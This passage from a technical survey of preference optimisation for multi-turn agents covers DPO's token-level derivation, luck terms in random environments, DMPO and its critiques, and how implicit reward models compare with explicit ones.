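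$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)} \right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the *state*, meaning the instruction and everything that happened before action $a_t$. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) uses this loss and leaves out all tokens from the environment. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) trains on whole attempts in this way, though it calls the resulting supervision coarse.

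The cancellation makes the loss easy to compute, but it doesn't show that minimising the loss gives the best policy. In the single-answer derivation, the optimum multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. For whole attempts, that would make every successful attempt more likely, including one that succeeded because the apple happened to be in the first cabinet. A policy can open that cabinet more often but can't change how often the apple is there, so the optimum may be a distribution over attempts that no policy could produce.

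### Tokens as actions

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) identified a setting in which the loss is exactly right. They treat ordinary text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. Any token may earn a reward, and the total reward determines which answer people prefer.

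Their derivation needs two quantities from reinforcement learning. The value $V^*(s)$ is the total reward, minus KL penalties, that the optimal policy expects to collect from state $s$ onwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in that state plus the value of the state that follows:

$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

The value is zero once the answer has ended. At each state the policy now faces a one-step problem like the one in the original derivation, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward, so the solution has the same form:

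$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta} \qquad\quad V^*(s) = \beta \log Z(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

Together these are the *soft Bellman equations*. They are "soft" because $V^*$ is a smoothed maximum. With a small $\beta$ it is close to the $Q^*$ of the best action, and with a large $\beta$ it is close to the average under the reference policy. (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues fold the reference policy's log-probability into $Q^*$, which changes the notation but not the result.)

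Taking logarithms and substituting for $Q^*$ gives the implicit reward of a single action:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Add this up over a whole answer. Each state between the first and the last contributes its value twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the values cancel. This is a *telescoping sum*, and it leaves

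$$\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Two answers to the same prompt share the starting state $s_0$, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels in the difference between their rewards, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did for single answers. This gives the loss at the start of this section.

Suppose the apple task has only two decisions, and that the start is worth 0.5, holding the apple 0.7, and walking to the fridge without it 0.1. The only reward is 1 for success at the end. The good attempt picks up the apple, which earns an implicit reward of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and then succeeds, which earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The bad attempt leaves the apple behind, which earns 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and then fails, which earns 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. The totals, 0.5 and −0.5, differ by 1, which is also the difference between the final rewards.

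Under the optimal policy, most of the blame therefore falls on the decision that caused the failure. A single preference pair doesn't reveal this split, because the loss depends only on the totals for the two sequences. The model has to learn it from many pairs that share some decisions and differ in others.

The implicit reward of one action equals $Q^* - V^*$, the *advantage*, which measures how much better the action is than following the optimal policy from that state. It is generally not the reward that the environment gave for that action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that this loses nothing that preferences could reveal. For single answers, two rewards are equivalent if they differ by a term that depends only on the input. For sequences, they are also equivalent if they differ by $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state, because those differences telescope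 too. The proof requires both attempts to start in the same state and run to the end.

The same paper gives another reason why preferred answers can lose probability during training. Averaged over the reference policy's own outputs, the implicit reward equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the policy changes. If developers fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers, those answers resemble its own outputs, so their average implicit reward should fall too. The researchers saw this drop when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries this way, but they saw little trend when they skipped the fine-tuning. Agent developers often include this step, fine-tuning the model on expert attempts before using the same attempts as the preferred half of each pair.

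### What chance adds

The telescoping sum works because each action determines the next state. For text this is true by construction, since adding a token to a text has only one possible result. For an agent it holds only until the agent finishes its message. After that, as Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, point out, the environment's reply may be random. The best an agent can do is consider the average over possible replies, so the equation for $Q^*$ becomes

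$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]$$

The sum over an attempt now subtracts the *expected* value of each next state but adds the value of the state that the agent actually reached. The two no longer cancel. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derive what is left over:

$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_t \Big( V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big] \Big)$$

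The last sum represents luck. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) obtain the same decomposition for reinforcement learning in general. An attempt's total reward is the starting value, plus the advantages of the agent's actions (skill), plus how much better or worse than expected the environment's responses were (luck). They illustrate this with two people who each buy a lottery ticket, where one wins although neither made a better choice.

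Comparing two attempts at the same task cancels their shared starting value but leaves the effect of luck, which can differ between them. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, this effect is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the individual steps. If every step is equally uncertain, this bound doubles when an attempt becomes four times as long.

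How much this matters depends on the environment. Xiong and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading its output. The same code gives the same output, so the luck term is zero and the simple loss is valid. Their method raised the score of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma-1.1 model from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on the harder MATH set. They collected new attempts during training, so the gain doesn't come from the loss alone. They write that the same loss is biased and can't lead to the optimal policy if the model interacts with a person or another language model.

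A simulated home falls in between. It may respond identically to identical commands, but an agent that doesn't know where the apple is can't predict what it will see when it opens a cabinet. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, count this partial observability as a source of randomness. Giving both attempts the same room doesn't remove the luck. If the apple is in cabinet 1, an attempt that starts there is luckier than one that starts with a drawer, even if both were equally reasonable places to look.

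### A safe action against a gamble

Suppose a task has one decision, between a safe action that always yields a reward of 0.6 and a gamble that yields 1 or 0 with equal chance, averaging 0.5. Developers repeatedly run each action once and prefer the attempt with the higher reward. The gamble wins half of these comparisons, because 1 beats 0.6. DPO fits the win rate, so its best margin is zero and it learns no preference between the two actions.

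The true optimal policy chooses the safe action more often than the reference policy does. The safe action's average reward is 0.1 higher, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of choosing it over the gamble by $e^{0.1/0.1} = e$, or about 2.7. If the reference policy chose each action half the time, the optimal policy would choose the safe one 73 per cent of the time, while DPO would leave it at 50 per cent.

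The problem gets worse if the gamble wins slightly more often. With a 55 per cent chance of winning, the gamble is worth 0.55, still less than the safe action's 0.6, but it now wins 55 per cent of the comparisons. DPO's margin becomes $\log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2$ in favour of the gamble, and a policy that began at 50 per cent ends up gambling 88 per cent of the time. The optimal policy would choose the safe action 62 per cent of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the misleading win rate. Comparing two gambles doesn't help either, because both attempts contain the same action and their terms cancel.

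Part of the problem is that the labels ignore how large the difference in reward is. Suppose the labels in the original example followed the Bradley–Terry model instead, so that a reward of 1 beat 0.6 only 60 per cent of the time and 0.6 beat 0 only 65 per cent of the time. The safe action would then win 52.3 per cent of all comparisons, and DPO would favour it by a factor of about 2.6, close to the correct 2.7. But agent datasets, including Song and colleagues', usually label the higher-scoring attempt as the winner every time.

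Paster and colleagues found the same weakness in a different family of methods, which train a model to predict the actions that went with a given final score. In their example, a safe action always scores 1, while one of the gambles sometimes scores 1 but averages −2.5. A model that imitates every attempt that scored 1 picks the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. They fix this by grouping recorded attempts by what the agent did and replacing each attempt's score with its group's average. On the gambling task, this method reached the maximum of 1.0, while the ordinary method averaged about zero. They note that most benchmarks for learning from recorded data are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem. The DPO equivalent would be to repeat each choice several times and compare average scores, which would require many more attempts.

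### Ways to take luck out of the comparison

Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate the value of each state, using it to calculate the luck in each attempt, and subtracting that from the margin. They did not test this, and they concede that it makes direct preference learning harder to distinguish from ordinary reinforcement learning. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) keeps value functions for multi-turn preferences. Hong and colleagues also learn values, but with a weighted version of the supervised loss, which trains the language model's own probabilities to approximate $Q^*$.

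*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that part of the token-level derivation still holds when the environment is random: the log-ratio between the optimal policy and the reference policy, multiplied by $\beta$, equals the advantage. However, the step from those advantages to the total reward of one attempt fails. A policy already optimised by reinforcement learning can therefore, in principle, still be used to score individual actions, even in environments where DPO on whole attempts would have learned the wrong preferences.

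A pair of actions taken from the same state is therefore also safer than a pair of whole attempts. Provided the label reflects which action is better on average, the difference between the two actions' implicit rewards is the difference between their $Q^*$ values, with no luck term. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) builds its pairs this way, with an expert's action preferred to the student model's in the same state.

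*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name for control problems in general. The method assumes that people compare clips of behaviour by *regret*, the amount by which the actions fall short of optimal ones, rather than by total reward, as is usually assumed. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, the total reward is zero for any short clip of a robot that never gets there, whether it moves towards the goal or away from it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) had found that regret predicts real human preferences better than total reward. Negative regret is a sum of advantages, and advantages are log-probabilities of the optimal policy up to a constant factor $\alpha$. The score of a clip is therefore $\sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$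 gives later steps less weight, and the loss compares the scores of two clips as DPO does. The version with a reference policy reduces to DPO when each clip is a single action from the same state.

Advantages already average over random outcomes, so this method needs neither a deterministic environment nor a shared starting state, but it needs labels based on regret. A judge who knows the odds can provide these labels and will mark the gamble as the worse choice even when it succeeds. A program that checks only the result can't provide them.

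Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with labels calculated from a fully trained policy. It beat earlier methods on five of the six when given one comparison for every two clips and no camera images. When learning from images, it was 1.6 times as fast as a method that first learned a reward, and used less than a quarter of the parameters. Results on a few hundred real human preferences were mixed. It scored 109.1 against 88.6 on one set of recordings of a simulated hopping robot, but 48.3 against 71.6 on one of a walking robot. A single person had apparently labelled the walking-robot clips by a fixed rule. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the method.

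### DMPO and the partition function

Shi and colleagues, who proposed DMPO (direct multi-turn preference optimization), raise a stronger objection to DPO for agents, arguing that the partition function cannot cancel over several turns. In the single-answer solution, the reward of one action is $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(s)$. The total reward of an attempt therefore includes one $\beta \log Z(s_t)$ term for each state. Two attempts pass through different states, so these terms remain when their rewards are compared.

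That appears to contradict the telescoping result because the two arguments use different formulas for the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues put the immediate reward $r(s,a)$ in the exponent, which is correct for an agent that takes only one action. For an agent that plans ahead, the exponent contains $Q^*(s,a)$, which includes the value of the next state. Since $\beta \log Z(s)$ is $V^*(s)$, every partition function after the first then appears once with each sign and cancels. A discount factor doesn't change this, because the discounted values telescope in the same way. The claim that the partition function fails to cancel is therefore too strong for deterministic environments with a shared starting state. In random environments, a term does remain, but it reflects only chance in the state transitions.

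Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by changing what the penalty measures. Instead of comparing the two policies' choices in each state, they compare how often each policy visits each combination of state and action. This *state-action occupancy measure* is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{\sum_{t<T} \gamma^{t}\, P_{\pi}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)}{\sum_{t<T} \gamma^{t}}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, counted from $t = 0$, and the denominator makes the total equal one. The new goal is to maximise the average reward under $d^{\pi}$ minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(d^{\pi} \,\|\, d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})$. By the same steps as for a single answer, the solution is

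$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

Now $Z$ is one constant for the whole problem, because the sum runs over all states as well as all actions. But each step still adds a $\beta \log Z$ term, so an attempt of twelve steps has more of these terms than one of seven. To remove them, Shi and colleagues divide each attempt's discounted reward by the sum of its discount weights, $(1-\gamma^{T})/(1-\gamma)$. This *length normalisation* leaves one $\beta \log Z$ in each attempt, and the two cancel when the attempts are compared.

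Finally, they replace the occupancy measures with action probabilities. The chance of reaching a particular step by a particular route is the product of the action probabilities so far and the environment's responses. The responses are the same for both policies and drop out of the ratio. The first action's probability appears in the term for every step, and the last action's in only one. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ for one action. Collecting the terms for each action gives an attempt a weighted score $S$, and the DMPO loss compares the preferred attempt's score $S_w$ with the rejected attempt's score $S_l$:

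$$S = \beta \sum_{t<T} \phi(t,T)\, \log \rho_t \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[ \log \sigma( S_w - S_l ) \big]$$

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{t}\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

This is the same loss as at the start of the section, but with a weight on each action. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and five steps, the weights are 1.00, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. Later actions get less weight even without discounting: as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights approach 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. At $\gamma = 0$, only the first action counts.

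The weights also limit the influence of long attempts. Plain DPO gives every action a weight of 1, so a 20-step attempt has a total weight of 20. With DMPO at $\gamma = 0.9$, the total is about 7.2, and it can never exceed 10, however long the attempt is.

Whether early actions should get more weight depends on the task. In attempt B, the agent goes wrong at its second action, when it heads for the fridge without picking up the apple. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that action has a weight of 0.81 and the last action has a weight of 0.10. But a shopping agent that finds the right product and then forgets to select the colour makes its mistake near the end, where DMPO gives actions little weight.

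The derivation has gaps, some of which Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The formula for $d^{\pi^*}$ adjusts each state-action pair separately, but how often an agent visits one pair depends on how often it visits others. For example, an agent can't arrive at the table with a chilled apple more often than it has picked one up. Shi and colleagues therefore concede that there may be no policy that achieves this optimum for an arbitrary reward, and that in general no loss rigorously optimises the reinforcement learning goal in changing multi-turn environments. They call DMPO a good approximation. Their general claim about losses is fair for random environments but too pessimistic for deterministic ones, where the plain loss has an exact derivation.

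In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object that the length normalisation is a heuristic without a rigorous proof. It does change the assumption about preferences, which with little discounting now depend on average reward per step, so a success in five steps scores twice as high as a success in ten. Ma and colleagues also argue that DMPO counts the discount twice, though this is less clear under Shi and colleagues' assumption that the total discounted reward decides which attempt is preferred. SDPO compares stretches of equal length, so the constants cancel without normalisation.

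Shi and colleagues also expect the occupancy penalty to reduce compounding errors by steering the agent back to states that the expert visited. Some imitation learning methods work this way. But the final DMPO loss uses only the same recorded actions as plain DPO, so any advantage over DPO has to come from the weights in the loss. It contains no extra information about how to recover in a state that neither recorded attempt reached.

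### How DMPO performed

Shi and colleagues ran their tests in WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. After fine-tuning each model on expert attempts, they paired those attempts with the model's own, as Song and colleagues did, and always labeled the expert's as preferred. Many of the model's attempts contained repeated actions or meaningless words. They used these as the rejected attempts in the *noisy* setting, but removed them in the *clean* setting and used the rest.

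The table shows the average reward in the noisy setting over three training runs. "Seen" tasks resemble the training tasks, and "unseen" ones differ from them.

| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.474 | 0.540 |
| Llama-2, DMPO | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.433 | 0.550 |
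| Mistral, DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.883 |
| Mistral, DMPO | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.888 |

DMPO scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, but usually by very little. The largest gap in the table favours plain DPO, which scored 0.474 against 0.433 with Llama-2 on the seen ALFWorld tasks, a difference of about six tasks out of 140. On the 134 unseen tasks, DMPO's lead is between one and two tasks for Llama-2 and less than one for Mistral. DMPO also had one more setting to tune, $\gamma$, for which the researchers searched ten values in addition to nine for $\beta$.

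In the clean setting, they tested Llama-2 on two of the environments and compared its results with those of Song and colleagues, whose method, ETO, applies plain DPO over repeated rounds of new attempts.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| Best of 10 attempts | 0.638 | 0.702 | 0.576 |
| Fine-tuning on own successes | 0.636 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
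| PPO | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| ETO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |
| GPT-4, without training | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.644 |

Both preference methods clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning. Their scores differed by only 0.003 on WebShop and 0.006 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, but DMPO had a sizeable lead on seen ScienceWorld tasks. On WebShop, the quality of the rejected attempts mattered more than the choice of preference method. DMPO scored 0.666 with noisy rejected attempts and 0.701 with clean ones. A small $\gamma$, which reduces the influence of later steps, worked best with noisy attempts, while a larger value worked best with clean ones.

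The clearest evidence for the weights comes from an experiment on length. Shi and colleagues sorted the noisy rejected attempts from ScienceWorld into three groups by maximum length, with the same number of pairs in each, and trained Mistral on each group. As the rejected attempts got longer, performance fell rapidly with plain DPO but held up well with DMPO. One likely reason is that plain DPO can build a large margin on a long, repetitive attempt just by making the repeated action less likely, which teaches the agent little about the task. Because the experiment used only noisy attempts, it doesn't show whether DMPO would help as much with long attempts that fail for less trivial reasons.

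DMPO had no clear advantage over plain DPO in an independent comparison. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated conversations in which each speaker has a private goal, such as getting a good price. They used the same data for DMPO and for plain DPO applied to whole conversations. Averaged over scores for reaching the goal and for the relationship between the speakers, DMPO scored 5.43 and plain DPO 5.45, up from 5.16 after supervised fine-tuning. The two methods were also almost level with a Mistral model. Ma and colleagues' own method scored 5.63 with Llama, but its lead can't be credited to the loss alone because it also used different pairs, in which the preferred conversation branched off from the rejected one just before a mistake.

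## How well the implicit reward scores answers and steps

The derivations so far assume that training reaches its optimum, where the implicit reward is exact. Real training uses a limited set of pairs, so the resulting model may score new outputs incorrectly. These errors matter because developers also use DPO-trained models' scores to choose between answers, guide a search, and reward single steps during reinforcement learning.

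### Reading off a score

A score needs two probabilities for the same text, one from the trained policy and one from the reference policy. Take the first three actions of an agent that forgets to pick up the apple, with invented probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$:

| Action | Reference policy | Trained policy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| find apple | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| find fridge | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.139 |
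| open fridge | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.012 |

Each score is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio, so "find fridge" scores $0.1 \times \log(0.10/0.40) = -0.139$. The three scores add up to the score of the whole sequence, −0.127. In the same way, the scores of a step's tokens add up to the step's score. If the probability of "find" fell from 0.5 to 0.2 and that of "fridge" after it from 0.8 to 0.5, the two tokens score −0.092 and −0.047, which total −0.139. When an agent writes out its reasoning before acting, the reasoning tokens usually count towards the step's score too.

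Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proved what the running total means. After $t$ steps it equals

$$\sum_{i \le t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\, e^{\hat r_\theta(y)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the same kind of smoothed maximum as $V^*$ in the soft Bellman equations, taken over every way the reference policy might finish the answer. A step's score is the change in this value, so it measures how much the step improved or damaged the prospects of a good answer.

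The formula needs no step labels, but it holds for any two language models, trained or not, because the reference policy's probabilities for the remaining steps cancel inside the expectation. A step score can therefore be only as good as the model's scores for the complete answers that might follow.

### Comparison with an explicit reward model

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, using the same pairs and the same loss. The explicit version scores an answer by multiplying the model's internal vector for the finished answer by learned weights. The implicit version uses the log-ratio as the score. They measured accuracy as the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

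The researchers trained each of six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three times. One experiment used 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback, and another used 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. Both kinds of scorer ranked more than 99 per cent of their training pairs correctly. Each test set had 200 pairs. To test the effect of wording alone, the researchers had GPT-4.1 reword or translate the UltraFeedback test answers. They checked 40 of the reworded answers by hand and found 39 faithful to the original. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

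| Test pairs | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
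| RewardBench, maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit scorer was more accurate than the implicit one on ordinary test pairs in all 18 comparisons. It was also more accurate on the reworded and translated answers, averaging 66.5 per cent against 60.2 per cent. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit scorer was more accurate, with 72.0 per cent against 62.1 per cent.

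Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit scorers are less robust to changes of wording, but the chat results alone don't establish this. Both scorers lost about 7 points after rewording, and after translation the explicit scorer lost about 10 points while the implicit scorer lost about 3. The implicit scorer was lower before these changes and remained lower after them. The researchers respond that ordinary test pairs already involve a change of wording, because they resemble the training pairs in content but use different sentences.

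The mathematics results are better evidence. Both scorers reached 97 per cent on new RewardMATH pairs. On the mathematics questions in RewardBench, another test collection, the explicit scorer reached 98.8 per cent and the implicit scorer 51.5 per cent. The implicit scorer trained on chat scored 73.7 per cent on the same questions. Training on mathematics apparently made the implicit scorer worse at judging mathematics from another source, as one would expect if it had learned surface features of RewardMATH's solutions.

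An earlier study by Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found a different pattern. The researchers trained Gemma and Mistral models of 2 and 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset at a time and tested them on others. On the training dataset, the two kinds of scorer were about equally accurate, with the explicit one ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit scorer was ahead in more than 90 per cent, and the implicit scorer's accuracy was 3 per cent lower on average and 7 per cent lower in the worst case. Those datasets differed in both questions and answers, so the researchers then changed one at a time with Gemma-2B. In one test, scorers trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. In the other, the questions still came from UltraFeedback, but two Llama-3-8B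 models wrote new answers. The explicit scorer was more accurate in both tests. The result on news summaries contrasts with the implicit scorer's lead on new subjects in the 2025 experiments, though moving from Reddit posts to news is a smaller change than moving from chat to mathematics or code.

Lin and colleagues also measured how the gap affects training. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO, had it generate new answers, labelled these with one of the scorers and trained it again. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1 per cent after the first DPO training. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9 per cent with the explicit scorer's labels and to 11.1 per cent with the implicit scorer's.

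### Why wording affects the log-ratio

Razin and colleagues isolated the effect in a small experiment. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement and trained them to prefer answers such as "A truthful reply is yes" over ones such as "My judgement: no". They then tested reworded pairs, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope". Explicit scorers ranked all of these correctly. Implicit scorers got about 2 per cent right, far below chance, so training had pushed the reworded answers in the wrong direction.

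Their explanation follows one training step and asks how it changes the score of an answer outside the training data. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that the model's internal vectors stay fixed and only the last layer learns. For an explicit scorer, a step on the pair $(y^+, y^-)$ changes the score of a new answer $\bar y$ to the same question by an amount proportional to

$$\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \rangle$$

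where $h$ is the internal vector for a question and answer together. These vectors capture much of an answer's meaning. If the vector for "certainly" is close to the one for "yes", its score rises, even though the word never appeared in training.

For an implicit scorer, the change depends on which tokens the answers share. Suppose the answers are single words and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.2, "no" 0.2 and "nope" 0.1. A step that prefers "yes" to "no" raises the raw score of "yes" by one small unit, lowers that of "no" by one and leaves the other two unchanged. Rescaling the probabilities to add to one then subtracts 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 units from every word's log-probability. So "yes" gains 0.7 and "no" loses 1.3, while "certainly" and "nope" both lose 0.3, which means the scorer still scores those two equally.

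Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed internal vectors and one-word answers, an implicit scorer has an accuracy of exactly 50 per cent on pairs of words it never saw in training, however long training continues. An explicit scorer can rank the same pairs correctly if the vectors are well organised. For longer answers, the change in the implicit score is a sum over pairs of token positions, one in the new answer and one in the training answer. A pair tends to contribute negatively when the two tokens differ but each is likely in the other's place, as is typical of synonyms, so an answer that means the same as the preferred one can lose reward. The predicted pattern also appeared in their experiments, which did not freeze the vectors.

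### Scoring without being able to solve

Other researchers had suggested a different reason for the gap. An implicit scorer also generates text, so raising its score for a correct answer means making it more likely to generate that answer. If finding a correct answer is harder than checking one, the implicit scorer's task would seem to be harder.

Razin and colleagues reject this because scoring answers correctly requires only relative changes in their probabilities. To score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$, the total probability of correct answers doesn't need to grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. When $\beta$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. A model that finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore learn to rank all answers correctly and still succeed less than three times in a billion.

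The theorem shows only that such a scorer can exist. To test whether training produces one, the researchers used Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no fast general method for finding one is known. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid and an invalid route. On new networks, the implicit scorer picked the valid route 99.3 per cent of the time, and the explicit scorer did so 98.0 per cent of the time. The implicit scorer's model produced no valid routes when asked to generate them.

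Yuan and colleagues had seen the same separation in mathematics. DPO training made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct their best scorer of solutions but lowered its own accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 45.2 to 25.8 per cent.

Razin and colleagues also tested two smaller differences between the scorers. The gap remained when they gave the explicit scorer the vectors from every position in the answer, and when they removed the reference policy from the implicit scorer. They have no explanation for the implicit scorer's advantage on code and on RewardBench's mathematics.

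### Token scores and beam search

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO's token scores locate an error. They added two mistakes to a correct summary of a forum post about a job offer, changing a salary of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained with DPO on whole summaries, gave noticeably different scores to the tokens containing the mistakes and similar scores to the rest. It did this for the second mistake even though the first was already in the text. The researchers present this as a qualitative result from a few examples and did not count how often the scores find an error.

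Their second experiment used the implicit reward scores without computing them. Suppose a search chooses the next few tokens to maximise the total reward, including the KL penalty, plus the value of the state they lead to. When the implicit reward is substituted into that sum, the intermediate values cancel, leaving $\beta$ times the log-probability of the tokens under the trained policy, plus a constant. If the policy is optimal, searching for the most probable text is therefore the same as searching for the highest reward.

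*Beam search* does this by extending several partial texts at once and keeping the most probable ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five texts instead of one raised the win rate against the reference summaries by 10 to 15 per cent on 256 forum posts. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation, where a stronger search finds text that the learned reward scores too highly. They suggest it is safer to have a separate model generate complete answers and use the DPO-trained model only to rank them.

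### Step rewards from outcome labels

Yuan and colleagues tested this kind of ranking on mathematics. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, and training one usually requires a label for every step. Math-Shepherd, for example, gets these labels by completing the solution many times from each step. Yuan and colleagues instead labelled only the final answers. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trained the same model on the pairs with DPO.

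They then sampled 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from three different models. The scorer gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, and they kept the highest-scoring solution. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and sample count, 50.4 per cent of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 47.8 per cent for a version of Math-Shepherd trained on the same solutions. With 64 samples, accuracy rose from 9.6 to 28.8 per cent for Mistral-7B, from 44.6 to 57.0 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 63.2 to 72.2 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Math-Shepherd used about 39 times as much computation as the implicit version that used the least, which replaces DPO's pairs with a loss on single solutions. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not consistently improve the results.

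Some of the benefit existed before this training. Ranking solutions by their probability under the original Llama model already gave an average of 45.8 per cent, possibly because Meta had given that model preference training. Choosing the best complete solution also doesn't show that the score of each step is right, since a scorer could give bad solutions low scores without identifying where they went wrong.

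*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes systematic errors in process reward models more broadly and argues that researchers should judge these models by how much they help a policy learn. Testing implicit rewards this way means using their step scores in reinforcement learning.

### PRIME

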